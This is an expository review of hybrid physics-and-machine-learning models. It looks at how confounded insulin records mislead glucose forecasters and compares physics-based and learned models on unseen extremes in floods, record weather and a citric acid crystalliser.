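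For example, let p₁ be 0.02 per minute and G_b be 120 mg/dL. If extra insulin holds X at 0.01, glucose settles at 0.02 × 120/0.03, or 80 mg/dL. All three rates are positive, so more insulin always lowers glucose. The data determine the strength and speed of this effect but can't change its direction.

### How insulin can appear to raise glucose

Suppose that in the half hour after a meal, each gram of carbohydrate raises glucose by 1 mg/dL and each unit of insulin lowers it by 4 mg/dL. A patient takes one unit for every 10 g, so a 60 g meal comes with 6 units, and glucose rises by 60 − 24 = 36 mg/dL. A model with no record of the meals will learn that each unit of insulin raises glucose by 6 mg/dL.

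Recording the meals doesn't help if the patient always uses the same ratio. A model that adds a for each gram and b for each unit fits the data perfectly whenever 10a + b = 6:

| Effect of 1 g carbohydrate (a) | Effect of 1 unit insulin (b) | Forecast for 60 g and 6 units | Forecast for 6 units alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | +36 | −24 |
| 0.6 | 0 | +36 | 0 |
| 0 | 6 | +36 | +36 |
| −0.4 | 10 | +36 | +60 |

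Only the top row is correct, but no amount of data from this patient could distinguish it from the others. Real patients vary their ratios, so their records contain some information about the separate effects, but also a lot of noise.

High glucose also prompts people and pumps to give more insulin. *From Prediction to Practice* (2026) measured how this distorts the apparent effect of insulin in simulated patients. The correlation between insulin and later glucose was about 0.45 in ordinary records, but about −0.9 when the researchers changed the insulin themselves. For single doses, glucose rose by 7.5 mg/dL per unit in the records but fell by 3.3 mg/dL per unit when the researchers changed the dose. They tested only models without physiological equations, and having few parameters was not enough to protect those models from the misleading correlation.

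This correlation, like the link between antibiotics and sepsis, can hold in every hospital, so external validation may not detect it. The correlation stops holding when someone uses the model to choose a dose.

The minimal model excludes the bottom two rows of the table, but constraining the sign of insulin's effect doesn't fully solve the problem. If meals are missing from the records, the best fit in which insulin doesn't raise glucose is b = 0, which means insulin has no effect. A program that chose doses with such a model could give far too much insulin.

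### Where the network enters the equations

Stress, sleep, hormones and exercise all affect glucose, and the minimal model contains none of them. Researchers therefore add a neural network to it, usually in one of three places.

The network can correct the equations. *Hybrid mechanistic–machine learning PK/PD models with digital biomarkers*, a review of drug modelling, gives the example

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=-\frac{CL}{V}A+f_{NN}(\text{covariates},t)$$

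where A is the amount of drug in the body, CL is the rate at which the body clears it, V is the volume it spreads through, and f_NN is the network. In the glucose equation, a network that learned the correction +2XG would turn the total effect of insulin from −XG into +XG. The original term would still be there for anyone to read, with the correct sign.

The risk depends on which inputs the correction uses. *Quantifying postprandial glucose responses using a hybrid modeling approach* first fitted equations to people's glucose and insulin measurements after a sugary drink, then trained boosted trees to predict the remaining errors from personal characteristics. This kind of correction can't reverse the effect of a treatment that isn't one of its inputs.

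The network can also supply the parameters, so that p₃, for instance, changes during exercise. But if it makes p₃ negative, the model will predict that insulin raises glucose. Even if p₃ stays positive, a network that takes insulin as an input could produce the same error by raising the baseline G_b whenever the patient takes a dose. In *Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling* (Zou, Levine and colleagues, 2024), only heart rate and step count can change the parameters during the forecast, so an insulin dose cannot raise G_b.

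Finally, the network can replace a term. *A hybrid neural ordinary differential equation model of the cardiovascular system* uses a network to calculate a volume in the heart that has no exact formula and is slow to calculate otherwise. In the glucose equation, a network g(X, G) could replace XG, but nothing would force g to increase with X. Zou and colleagues also test an extreme case, the *mechanistic neural ODE* (ordinary differential equation), which replaces every term with a network and keeps only the diagram of which quantities influence which. The diagram shows that insulin affects glucose, but not whether insulin raises or lowers it.

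### Keeping the network from taking over

Meir, Linial and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes* that physical constraints often increase the training error, so training may lead a combined model to ignore its equations and rely on the neural network.

A common remedy is to penalise the size of the correction. *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* (Yin, Le Guen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method of this kind called APHYNITY. If F_p is the physical part and F_a is the network, it solves

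$$\min_{F_p,F_a}\ \|F_a\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dX}{dt}=F_p(X)+F_a(X)$$

where X now stands for the whole state of the system. The equations then explain as much of the data as they can, and the network learns only the remainder. On three kinds of physical system, the method did about as well as models with complete equations.

The smallest correction can still be wrong when treatments are correlated. In the meal example, suppose the equations contain the correct insulin effect of −4 but no meals. The network must then add 10 mg/dL for every unit of insulin taken with food, either as 1 mg/dL per gram of carbohydrate or as 10 mg/dL per unit of insulin. The two corrections are identical in every training case, so the penalty is the same for both, but with the second the model predicts that insulin raises glucose by 6 mg/dL per unit.

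*Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling* (Takeishi and Kalousis, 2021) instead penalises the difference between the model's output with and without the network's contribution. It also uses data generated from the equations alone to train the part of the model that estimates the physical parameters.

Another approach is to fit the equations first, freeze them, and train the network on the residuals. Zou and colleagues do this for one of their hybrids. Meir and colleagues also freeze the equations, but they split the network's correction into one part for the effect of treatment and another for everything else, which makes the total treatment effect easier to inspect. Freezing alone would not have prevented the error in the meal example, where the insulin term was correct from the start.

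### Adding known treatment effects to the training loss

Doctors seldom know exactly how much a treatment will change a patient's glucose, but they often know which of several treatments will leave it highest. Zou and colleagues add this knowledge to the training. For each record, the model forecasts average glucose under three altered treatments, such as 0, 50 or 100 g of extra carbohydrate. If u_i is the forecast for treatment i and k is the treatment that should give the highest glucose, the loss is

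$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{pred}}+\alpha\left(-\log\frac{e^{\varphi u_k}}{\sum_i e^{\varphi u_i}}\right)$$

L_pred is the ordinary prediction error, α is the weight on the ranking penalty, and φ controls how sharply that penalty responds to differences between forecasts. With φ = 0.1, forecasts of 150, 160 and 170 mg/dL for the three amounts give a ranking penalty of 0.41. The same forecasts in reverse order give 2.41.

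The data come from a study of exercise in 497 adults with type 1 diabetes. Zou and colleagues chose participants under 40 whose pumps did not adjust insulin automatically. An early version of the paper used 94 exercise sessions from 32 people and forecast glucose during exercise. A later version used 143 sessions from 78 people and forecast glucose in the half hour after exercise.

They compared nine models. One was the full UVA/Padova simulator, a set of equations with 21 state variables that American regulators accept as a substitute for pre-clinical trials of automated insulin pumps. Three were hybrids that gave the neural network increasing freedom, and five were black boxes, including a transformer and a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, an older design for sequences. Each model had to pick which of three treatments would give the highest glucose. The treatments varied the carbohydrate,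 the insulin, a choice between the two, or the intensity of exercise. Random guessing would be wrong 67% of the time.

Zou and colleagues found that hybrids trained on prediction error alone forecast glucose more accurately than either the simulator or the black boxes. But their graphs of error rates show that hybrids that gave the network more freedom picked the wrong treatment more often. Most of the black boxes were wrong more than 67% of the time, which is worse than guessing and suggests that they had learned reversed effects. In one example, the mechanistic neural ODE forecast the highest glucose when the person ate nothing extra, the same mistake as in the bottom row of the meal table.

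With α at 0.01 or 0.1, the hybrids made very few ranking errors and their forecasts stayed about as accurate. The black boxes also ranked treatments better as α increased. The simulator still made some ranking errors because it lacks some processes involved in exercise.

Accurate forecasts did not guarantee a correct ranking because prediction error depends only on the treatments people took. All four models in the meal table have zero error on the recorded meals. The ranking penalty also covers combinations absent from the records, where the four models differ.

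Zou and colleagues also trained models on changes in carbohydrate or insulin alone, then tested them on 45 g of carbohydrate combined with 2.25, 3 or 4.5 units of insulin. Moderate values of α still reduced the ranking errors of most models. In another test, they corrupted 5%, 10% or 20% of the training rankings. Any weight on the ranking was better than none, but when many rankings were corrupted, a high weight gave worse results than a lower one, as it would with a mistaken theory.

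These results show that the models follow the experts' ranking, but they don't show that the models predict the effects of treatment, because nobody observed what would have happened under the altered treatments. A model can rank treatments correctly while getting the size of the effect badly wrong. For example, forecasts of 150, 151 and 152 mg/dL for 0, 50 and 100 g would match the ranking. The test data may also not have been independent of the training data. In the later version, Zou and colleagues divided the data by session, and 65 people contributed two sessions, so the same person could appear in both sets.

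### Good forecasts with the wrong response to insulin

Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Lee and Shakeri (2026), in *Interventional Flow Matching*, measure the size of the response as well as its direction. Their model, IFM, has no physiological equations. Instead, training penalises the network when its response to insulin or carbohydrate falls outside a plausible range. If E is the response and ℓ and u are the limits of the range, the penalty is

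$$\max(0,\ell-E)+\max(0,E-u)$$

For insulin, both limits are negative, so the penalty applies if insulin raises glucose or has no effect. The sign constraint in the minimal model, by contrast, allows insulin to have no effect.

The data cover 56 days for each of 100 virtual adults in the UVA/Padova simulator, with 80 for training, 10 for choosing settings and 10 for testing. All the rival models in the table used some version of Zou and colleagues' ranking loss. Error is the root mean squared error of predictions two hours ahead, in mg/dL. Direction and ranking are consistency scores, where 1 is perfect.

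| Model | Error | Direction | Ranking | Size of insulin response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFM without its penalty | 18.30 | 0.478 | 0.002 | 15.80 |
| IFM with its penalty | 24.90 | 0.938 | 0.918 | 7.59 |
| LSTM | 13.11 | 0.899 | 0.803 | 3.29 |
| Black-box neural ODE | 20.91 | 0.941 | 0.894 | 1.14 |
| Hybrid with the Hovorka glucose equations | 19.36 | 0.762 | 0.609 | 2.94 |
| Hybrid with reduced UVA/Padova equations | 33.28 | 0.667 | 0.497 | 0.67 |

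IFM forecast more accurately without its penalty but almost never ranked the doses correctly. The penalty corrected the ranking but increased the forecast error two hours ahead by 36%.

The two hybrids ranked treatments worse than the LSTM and the black-box neural ODE, which contain no physiological equations. Since the hybrids were also trained with the ranking loss, this suggests that physiological equations may add little to the ranking once training includes the known direction of each effect. This is only one comparison, run by the developers of IFM, who chose the competing models' settings for accurate forecasting. The hybrid with reduced UVA/Padova equations did worst even though the full simulator had generated the data, so difficulties in training it may explain part of the result. The study did not compare the forecasts with what the simulator would have produced under the altered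 doses.

Tests of whether a forecast moves in the right direction should count no movement as a failure. *PMB-NN* (2026) increases the insulin or carbohydrate in real participants' records and counts how often the forecast responds correctly. It counts an unchanged forecast as correct, so a model that ignored insulin would pass every insulin test.

### Tests on new patients, doses and schedules

Meir and colleagues tested whether models could choose a dose of the general anaesthetic propofol that would produce a target concentration in the brain without being too high. The physiological equations describe how the drug moves from the blood into muscle and fat and, after a delay, into the brain.

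The team took the age, sex, weight, height and previous opioid treatment of 12,155 patients from MIMIC-IV, a Boston database, and simulated their drug levels with a detailed model based on about 1,000 people. The hybrid combined older, simpler equations, based on 24 healthy adults, with neural networks that corrected the equations for the blood and brain. The team compared it with the older equations alone and with a neural ODE without physiological equations. They trained the networks only on patients aged 60 or under with a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or less.

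Each model chose a dose for every test patient, and the team measured how far it was from the best dose in the simulation. These are the rankings, averaged over 20 repetitions:

| Test patients | Smallest error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training patients | Neural ODE | Older equations |
| Over 60 or BMI above 30 | Hybrid | Older equations |
| Over 60 and BMI above 30 | Hybrid | Neural ODE |

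This is the clearest result in favor of hybrids for unfamiliar patients. The equations alone were inaccurate, but they limited the errors where the networks had no training data. They also carried information that the neural ODE lacked, because they were based on data from 24 adults aged 26 to 81. Another set of equations generated the simulated patients' outcomes, so these patients may have suited the hybrid better than real ones would.

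The experiment also lacked the kind of spurious correlation found in the insulin records. Meir and colleagues assume that nobody adjusts the dose in response to the patient's changing state, and that the dose doesn't depend on unrecorded characteristics. A model can therefore do well on this test and still learn the wrong effect from records of doctors' decisions.

The review *From time-series deep learning to physics-constrained population pharmacokinetics* describes a test by Lu and colleagues on trastuzumab emtansine, a breast cancer drug. The data covered doses given weekly and every three weeks. Neural ODEs predicted drug concentrations substantially better than an LSTM or boosted trees for a schedule that was not in the training data. The review attributes this to the model's continuous-time form. A neural ODE need not contain pharmacological equations, so the result is weaker evidence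 for theory than the propofol experiment.

*Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) uses a flexible statistical model with physiological constraints to choose mealtime insulin doses. In simulation, the model's doses affected the patients' later glucose. With clinical trial records, the researchers could only compare the model's doses with those clinicians had recommended. Agreement with clinicians is reassuring, but where the doses differed, the records don't show what glucose would have been under the model's dose.

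| Test | What was new | Did the treatment change? | Source of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Exercise sessions | Yes, in hypothetical forecasts | Experts' ranking |
| Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues | Virtual patients | Yes, in hypothetical forecasts | Expected direction and ranking |
| Meir and colleagues | Older and heavier patients | Yes, each model chose a dose | Simulation |
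| Lu and colleagues | Dosing schedule | Yes | Drug concentrations |
| Insulin dosing, simulated | Meals after the first two days | Yes, the model chose the doses | Simulation |
| Insulin dosing, trial records | Past glucose records | No | Comparison with clinicians' doses |

None of these studies let a hybrid model choose treatments for real patients and then measured the results. In the tests with altered or newly chosen doses, the outcomes were simulated or based on what experts expected. Simulations let researchers test dangerous doses safely, but they cover only the physiology built into the simulator.

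### Small samples, uncertain parameters and missing equations

Several of these studies involved few people, so they may not include anyone who responds to insulin unusually. Zou and colleagues tested on about 24 sessions at a time, and IFM's test set had ten virtual adults.

The data also may not determine the parameters. In the minimal model, if insulin stays at a steady level for long enough, insulin action settles at

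$$X=\frac{p_3}{p_2}(I-I_b)$$

so steady records reveal only the ratio p₃/p₂. With p₂ = 0.02 per minute, insulin action falls by half in 35 minutes once insulin returns to its baseline. With p₂ = 0.01 and half the p₃, it takes 69 minutes, although the steady glucose level is the same. A model with the wrong pair could recommend another dose while the previous one was still acting. As with the epidemic equations earlier, the model can have the correct form and fit the data well but still predict badly under new conditions.

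Larger models make this problem worse. The version of the UVA/Padova simulator that Zou and colleagues fitted has 53 adjustable parameters, while the sensor records only glucose. Removing parts of the equations did not make their hybrid models noticeably less accurate. *Automatic and Structure-Aware Sparsification of Hybrid Neural ODEs* (Zou and Tian, 2025) automates this simplification and tests it on 342 glucose records from 105 patients.

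Adding a network also makes the parameters harder to interpret. Meir and colleagues treat estimates of unknown physical parameters as values that make the combined model work, and warn against reading them as the true values. An estimate of "insulin sensitivity" may therefore partly compensate for errors elsewhere in the model. *Sensitivity-driven Personalization of a Glucoregulatory Model for Digital Twin Therapeutics* (2026) recommends checking whether the parameters are physiologically plausible and how the model responds to hypothetical treatments before using it to plan therapy.

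Many outcomes have no agreed equations. Physiologists can measure and describe the processes that glucose and drug concentrations follow, but length of stay in intensive care also depends on staffing, discharge policy and doctors' judgement, which no accepted equations describe. Researchers can still constrain the direction of an effect, as IFM does, but only where doctors agree on that direction for all the patients the model will cover.

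## Physics-based and learned models on unseen extremes

Unlike length of stay in hospital, floods, weather and industrial processes have agreed equations. Engineers and scientists have used these to test whether theory helps a model predict events more extreme than any in its training data. The results are mixed. Water-balance equations did little better than neural networks on the largest floods. A leading physics-based weather model beat several AI models on record-breaking events, but newer AI systems that forecast probabilities have since beaten a physics-based system on record heat. In a small industrial experiment, equations with a simple correction did best.

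### Extrapolation is a different problem from shortcuts

*Extrapolation* is prediction beyond the range of the training data. A model that relies on a spurious correlation fails when the correlation stops holding. In a record flood, rain still makes the river rise, but a model that uses only rain, a true cause, can still fail because it wasn't trained on how high the river rises after that much rain. In the decomposition by Cai and colleagues, this loss falls under the last term, which covers inputs that were rare or absent in training.

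Poor extrapolation and reliance on shortcuts can both come from underspecification, where different models fit the training data equally well. Suppose that in storms of up to 60 mm, half the rain reaches the river. A straight line fits these storms perfectly, and so does a curve that follows the line up to 60 mm and then stays flat. For a 150 mm storm, the line predicts 75 mm of flow and the curve predicts 30 mm. Equations can rule out the flat curve, so good results on extremes would support using equations for extrapolation, but they wouldn't show that the same equations protect against shortcuts.

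### Floods in 531 American river basins

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, used 34 years of daily records from each of 531 American river basins. For each river, they estimated the five-year flood, a flow exceeded in one year out of five on average. They trained the models only on years when the river stayed below that level and tested them on years when it went above. This gave 9,489 years of training data and 3,429 years of test data, with gaps between them to keep test information out of the training data.

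They compared three models:

- The LSTM, a type of network that also appeared in the glucose studies, received a year of daily weather and 27 fixed facts about each basin, such as its soil and vegetation.
- HBV is a water-balance model. It treats snow, soil and groundwater as a series of buckets that fill and drain, with 14 adjustable parameters.
- The hybrid runs 16 copies of HBV side by side and averages their flows. An LSTM sets 13 parameters for each copy and two more for the passage of water downstream, which makes 210 in total.

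The team measured overall accuracy by the *Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency* (NSE):

$$\text{NSE}=1-\frac{\sum_t (Q_t-\hat Q_t)^2}{\sum_t (Q_t-\bar Q)^2}$$

Here Q is the observed flow on day t, Q̂ is the predicted flow and Q̄ is the river's average flow. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average every day scores 0. The median score across the basins was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV.

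These scores cover every day of the test years, including many with ordinary flows. The team also compared the models' errors at 17,580 flood peaks. The LSTM did slightly better on floods with return periods of up to 25 years. On rarer floods, the LSTM and the hybrid were about equal, and they differed less than networks with different random starting points did. On floods rarer than one in 100 years, HBV did about as well, but the typical error was close to 60%, too large to call any of the models successful.

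The LSTM and the hybrid, which both use neural networks, had an advantage in training data. They learned from all 531 basins together, while the team fitted HBV to each basin separately. A flow that was extreme for one river may have been ordinary for another, so the networks' training data could have included flows like it. Part of the gap between 0.75 and 0.64 may therefore come from the additional data.

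### A ceiling on the network's predictions

The LSTM also had a limit that no amount of rain could overcome. Its last step adds up 128 internal values h, each multiplied by a weight w, plus a constant b. The design of the network keeps every h between −1 and 1, so the predicted flow must satisfy

$$\hat Q=b+\sum_{j=1}^{128}w_jh_j\;<\;b+\sum_{j=1}^{128}|w_j|$$

The weights come from training, so a network trained on small floods tends to have a low limit on the flow it can predict. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues calculated a limit of 83.9 mm per day, measured as a depth of water over the whole basin, and the network's highest prediction was 78.9 mm. In the Pacific Northwest, where the hybrid did better on the rarest floods, seven of the ten basins with the largest errors had floods above the limit.

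HBV and the hybrid have no such ceiling, because their buckets can hold any amount of water and whatever enters must eventually leave. They predicted higher peaks than the LSTM and had slightly smaller errors on the most extreme floods. The team points out that its experiment made the ceiling lower than it would be in practice, since a flood service would train on every large flood in its records. But a ceiling would remain, which matters to an engineer designing a dam for a flood larger than any recorded.

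### Why correct physics can fail to help

The equations also underestimated the largest floods. HBV sends all water through buckets that drain gradually and has no path for rain that runs straight off the surface. In dry basins, where short, violent storms cause many floods, the LSTM did better than the hybrid. The hybrid's network could adjust a parameter to speed up part of the flow, but during intense storms the parameter reached the limits the modellers had set.

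Inaccurate rainfall records can cause errors even when a model's equations are right. In two Oregon basins, more water flowed out during the flood than the gauges had recorded as rain. Melting snow may explain some of the difference, but gauges also miss rain, and estimates of rainfall over a whole basin tend to be less accurate in extreme storms.

Suppose 100 mm of rain falls, the ground retains 20 mm and the river carries 80 mm. If the gauges record only 70 mm of rain, a model that conserves mass and assumes the same 20 mm loss can predict at most 50 mm of river flow. Mass conservation is correct, but enforcing it carries the gauges' error into the prediction. A neural network that had to conserve mass would have the same limit. An unconstrained network can learn from past floods that the river carries more water than the recorded rainfall would produce, and raise its predictions.

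This correction becomes inaccurate when the gauges catch a different share of the rain. If they catch 70% in ordinary storms, the network learns in effect to divide the reading by 0.7. In an extreme storm where they catch only 50 mm out of 100 mm, the network will predict as if 71 mm had fallen. If the weather service installs accurate gauges, the network will predict as if 143 mm had fallen in the same storm. The correction depends on the gauges and not on the river, so it is a spurious correlation that may improve predictions as long as the gauges stay the same.

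### Central European rivers, one at a time

In *Beyond Observed Extremes* (2025), Guan, Shan and colleagues trained three water-balance models, an LSTM and three hybrids separately for each of 416 catchments in central Europe, so the models couldn't benefit from other catchments' data. They left years with floods above the ten-year level out of the training data. Each catchment had about three such floods. The table gives the median error at the flood peak.

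| Model | Floods below the ten-year level | Floods above it |
|---|---|---|
| HBV | −50.6% | −65.6% |
| SIMHYD | −53.3% | −69.2% |
| GR4J | −41.0% | −54.3% |
| LSTM | −42.8% | −59.7% |
| HBV hybrid | −35.6% | −55.0% |
| SIMHYD hybrid | −36.9% | −56.2% |
| GR4J hybrid | −35.6% | −55.7% |

All the models underestimated the unseen floods by more than half. GR4J, a water-balance model with only four parameters, had the smallest error, although the hybrids were close. GR4J also slightly outperformed the LSTM across all flows in the excluded years, with a median NSE of 0.61 against 0.59. The LSTM's clear lead in the American study may therefore have depended on learning from many basins at once, but the two studies also used different regions, inputs and model versions.

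The choice of physics-based model mattered as much as the choice between physics-based and learned models. On the unseen floods, GR4J and SIMHYD differed by about 15 percentage points, and the LSTM fell between them.

Guan and colleagues' hybrids reversed the order used in the American hybrid, where a network chose the parameters and the equations calculated the flow. They ran the equations first, then used an LSTM to calculate the flow from the equations' estimates of snow, soil water and groundwater, so the ceiling on the network's output remained. On unseen floods, the hybrids mostly predicted peaks no higher than the largest flood in their training data, and their advantage over the equations disappeared quickly once a flood reached twice that size.

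### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Weather forecasters have much more complete equations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs a model called HRES, which uses equations of motion and energy to calculate how the atmosphere will change. AI weather models learn to forecast from decades of past weather. Their training data, called ERA5, come from a physics-based model adjusted to fit observations, so the AI models have learned some physics indirectly.

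Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared the physics-based model HRES with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. They released the study as a preprint in August 2025, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, and published it in a journal in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each small cell of the land surface and each calendar month, they took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind from 1979 to 2017 as the records. The weather in 2020 broke the heat records 162,751 times, the cold records 32,991 times and the wind records 53,345 times.

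Over all days, most of the AI models forecast temperature better than HRES, and all of them forecast wind better. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost all lead times, and its advantage was largest in forecasts a few days ahead. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity. The models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation and behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap.

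Zhang also co-wrote a later study, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shows the size of the difference by comparing HRES with three AI models on the weather of 2022. "Missed" is the share of actual records that a model failed to forecast, and "false" is the share of its forecast records that did not happen.

| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false | Cold: missed | Cold: false | Wind: missed | Wind: false |
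|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 49% | 46% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 70% | 37% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 65% | 22% | 90% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 94% | 43% | 96% | 76% |

HRES missed the fewest records of every kind but raised many false alarms. For every 100 actual heat records, it forecast about 152, of which 53 were correct. Aurora forecast 38, of which 27 were correct. A city that can cheaply open cooling centres may prefer HRES, while one that must close its schools may prefer Aurora. For wind, HRES did better than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on both missed records and false alarms.

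### How the scoring can decide the winner

Zhang and colleagues' main comparison used only records that happened, so it didn't count false alarms. A forecaster can do well on such a test by predicting extremes too often, a problem statisticians call the *forecaster's dilemma*. Zhang and colleagues discuss this problem and report that HRES also did better on tests that counted false alarms.

Even two forecasts with exactly the same information can produce the pattern they found. Let Y be the temperature, measured in standard deviations from normal, and let z be a signal on the same scale that has a correlation of 0.8 with it. Training to minimise squared error gives the forecast 0.8z, which is cautious because the signal is imperfect. Another model simply forecasts z. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, the results are:

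| Forecast | Mean squared error, all days | Average shortfall when Y = 3 | Average shortfall when Y = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8z | 0.36 | 1.08 | 1.44 |
| z | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The cautious forecast is more accurate overall but less accurate on extremes, and its shortfall grows with the temperature. Yet it has no cap, since 0.8z keeps rising as z does. The AI models in these comparisons were trained mostly to minimise errors of this kind, so a growing shortfall alone doesn't show that they can't extrapolate.

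Biegert and colleagues found support for this explanation when they separated how much information each forecast contained from how well its values were scaled. The forecasts contained roughly similar amounts of information about extremes, and scaling explained most of the gap. HRES did better when they scored only the records that occurred. The AI models did better at longer lead times on a score that included false alarms, but that score penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, so it favors cautious forecasts.

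An earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), adjusted every model's forecasts in the same way before scoring them. After this adjustment, GraphCast and Fuxi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. The adjustment used the test data, so the scores measure what the forecasts could achieve rather than what a weather service would have obtained at the time.

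### AI systems that forecast probabilities

Zhang and colleagues expected AI models that forecast probabilities to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather, because they learn from the same past weather. Two studies from October 2026 tested this by comparing AI systems' forecasts for 2022 with the European Centre's *ensemble*, a set of 50 physics-based forecasts with slightly different starting conditions.

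Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared AI and physics-based forecasts of record heat in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. Three days ahead, the AI systems WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen had Brier scores for heat records that were 24% and 21% lower (better) than the physics-based ensemble's. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

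A simple statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%. It also improved the ensemble's Brier score by 14%, which narrowed the AI systems' lead but did not eliminate it. Much of the ensemble's trouble with records therefore came from errors detectable in past forecasts, such as too narrow a range of outcomes.

The result also depends on what counts as the true temperature. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the European Centre's analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI systems had been adjusted to match the European Centre's analysis. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth instead, most of the AI systems' advantage disappeared, and the physics-based ensemble did better on some night-time records. The AI systems again did better when compared against measurements from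 5,778 weather stations, by 10% and 7% for forecasts three days ahead.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI systems on heat, cold and wind, raising the threshold in steps above the old record. They scored forecasts on both the probability and the size of a record. Two days ahead, the AI systems scored 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble for heat at the old record, and 55–62% better at two local standard deviations beyond it. For cold, they scored 34–41% better at the old record and 20–42% better at the higher threshold. The results for wind were less consistent. Three systems scored 16–19% better at the old record, but the fourth scored 29% worse, and two of the three scored slightly worse than the ensemble for the most extreme winds ten days ahead.

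The large gains for extreme heat are weaker evidence than they seem. Only 28 cases passed the highest threshold, and some of them may belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble also forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so an AI system could score much better mainly by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases that did occur, WeatherNext 2 was 18% less accurate than the physics-based ensemble, as measured by a related score. For extreme cold, however, all four AI systems also did better than the ensemble on the events that happened.

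Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated the earlier comparison of single forecasts. For temperature, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but larger errors when measured against the European Centre's analysis. For the strength of record winds, HRES had smaller errors against both datasets. The evidence favoring the physics-based model is therefore stronger for wind than for heat, although this comparison also covers only records that happened.

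### A tank of citric acid

The crystalliser experiment is far smaller and addresses a different question: how much freedom to give the learned part of a hybrid model. In *Evaluating Extrapolation of Modular Hybrid Process Models for Pilot-Scale Batch Separation Processes*, Villumsen, Huusom and colleagues (2026) studied a tank in which operators boil water off a citric acid solution until crystals form. They had data from only seven batches, each with different starting conditions and operator adjustments. They left out one whole batch at a time, trained each model on the other six and predicted the missing one.

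The rate of evaporation r depends on the difference between the pressure of water vapour from the liquid and the pressure in the tank:

$$r=f(T,x)\cdot k\,\big(p_{\text{sat}}(T)\,x-p\big)$$

T is the temperature, x is the proportion of water in the solution, p_sat is the vapour pressure of pure water, p is the pressure in the tank and k is a fitted constant. A second equation gives the temperature from the heat that steam supplies and the heat that evaporation removes. The factor f is 1 in the purely mechanistic model and either a linear function or a small neural network in the hybrids, where a similar factor can correct the heat supply. Errors in the table combine temperature and mass, and the last column gives the standard deviation over the seven left-out batches.

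| Model | Training error | Error on left-out batches | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations only | 2.77 | 3.32 | 1.01 |
| Equations with linear correction | 1.85 | 1.88 | 0.61 |
| Equations with neural correction | 1.79 | 2.27 | 1.96 |
| Neural network in place of whole terms | 1.20 | 2.91 | 2.77 |
| Learned curves inside the equations | 2.33 | 13.4 | 2.49 |

The more freedom the neural network had, the better it fitted the training batches and the worse it predicted new ones. The linear correction had almost the same error on training and new batches. With seven batches, the linear correction's lead over the neural correction is small compared with the variation between batches, but its errors were much more consistent.

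Simplicity does not fully explain the result. The model in the last row replaced known relations, such as the one between temperature and vapour pressure, with polynomials only slightly more complex than straight lines, and it did far worse than the neural networks. Villumsen and colleagues explain that the equations can magnify a small error in such a curve when conditions change. More detailed chemistry didn't help. When they replaced the values for pure water with published values for citric acid solutions and adjusted the water term to match, the error rose slightly, to 3.42.

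The linear correction modestly improved predictions of when crystals would form, reducing the typical error from 8.6 minutes with the equations alone to 6.7 minutes.

### What differs between the cases

| Case | Equations | Inputs | Distance from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| American floods | Rough summary of each basin | Rainfall often inaccurate in extreme storms | Above the local five-year flood, but the networks saw other basins |
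| Central European floods | Rough summary of each catchment | Possible errors in rainfall and flow | Above the local ten-year flood, with no other catchments to learn from |
| Record weather | Detailed, with approximations for small-scale processes | Good estimate of the starting weather | Beyond the local record, but the models saw the whole world |
| Crystalliser | Main heat and evaporation relations known | Some disturbances unmeasured | New batches with different starting conditions and operation |

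Physics does not have its clearest advantage in weather, even though its equations are most complete there. Learned weather models also have the most data, about 40 years of global records, and they start from the same kind of physics-based estimate of current conditions. The crystalliser's equations are much simpler, yet they helped even a limited correction predict new batches, probably because six training batches are too few for a network to learn the process reliably. In the earlier calculation, theory also helped most when data were scarce.

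A model with strict equations depends more on good inputs, because it can't learn to compensate for a faulty gauge. Such a model may still be the safer choice if someone is likely to replace the gauge. The flood studies did not test this, since they used the same kinds of measurements in training and testing.

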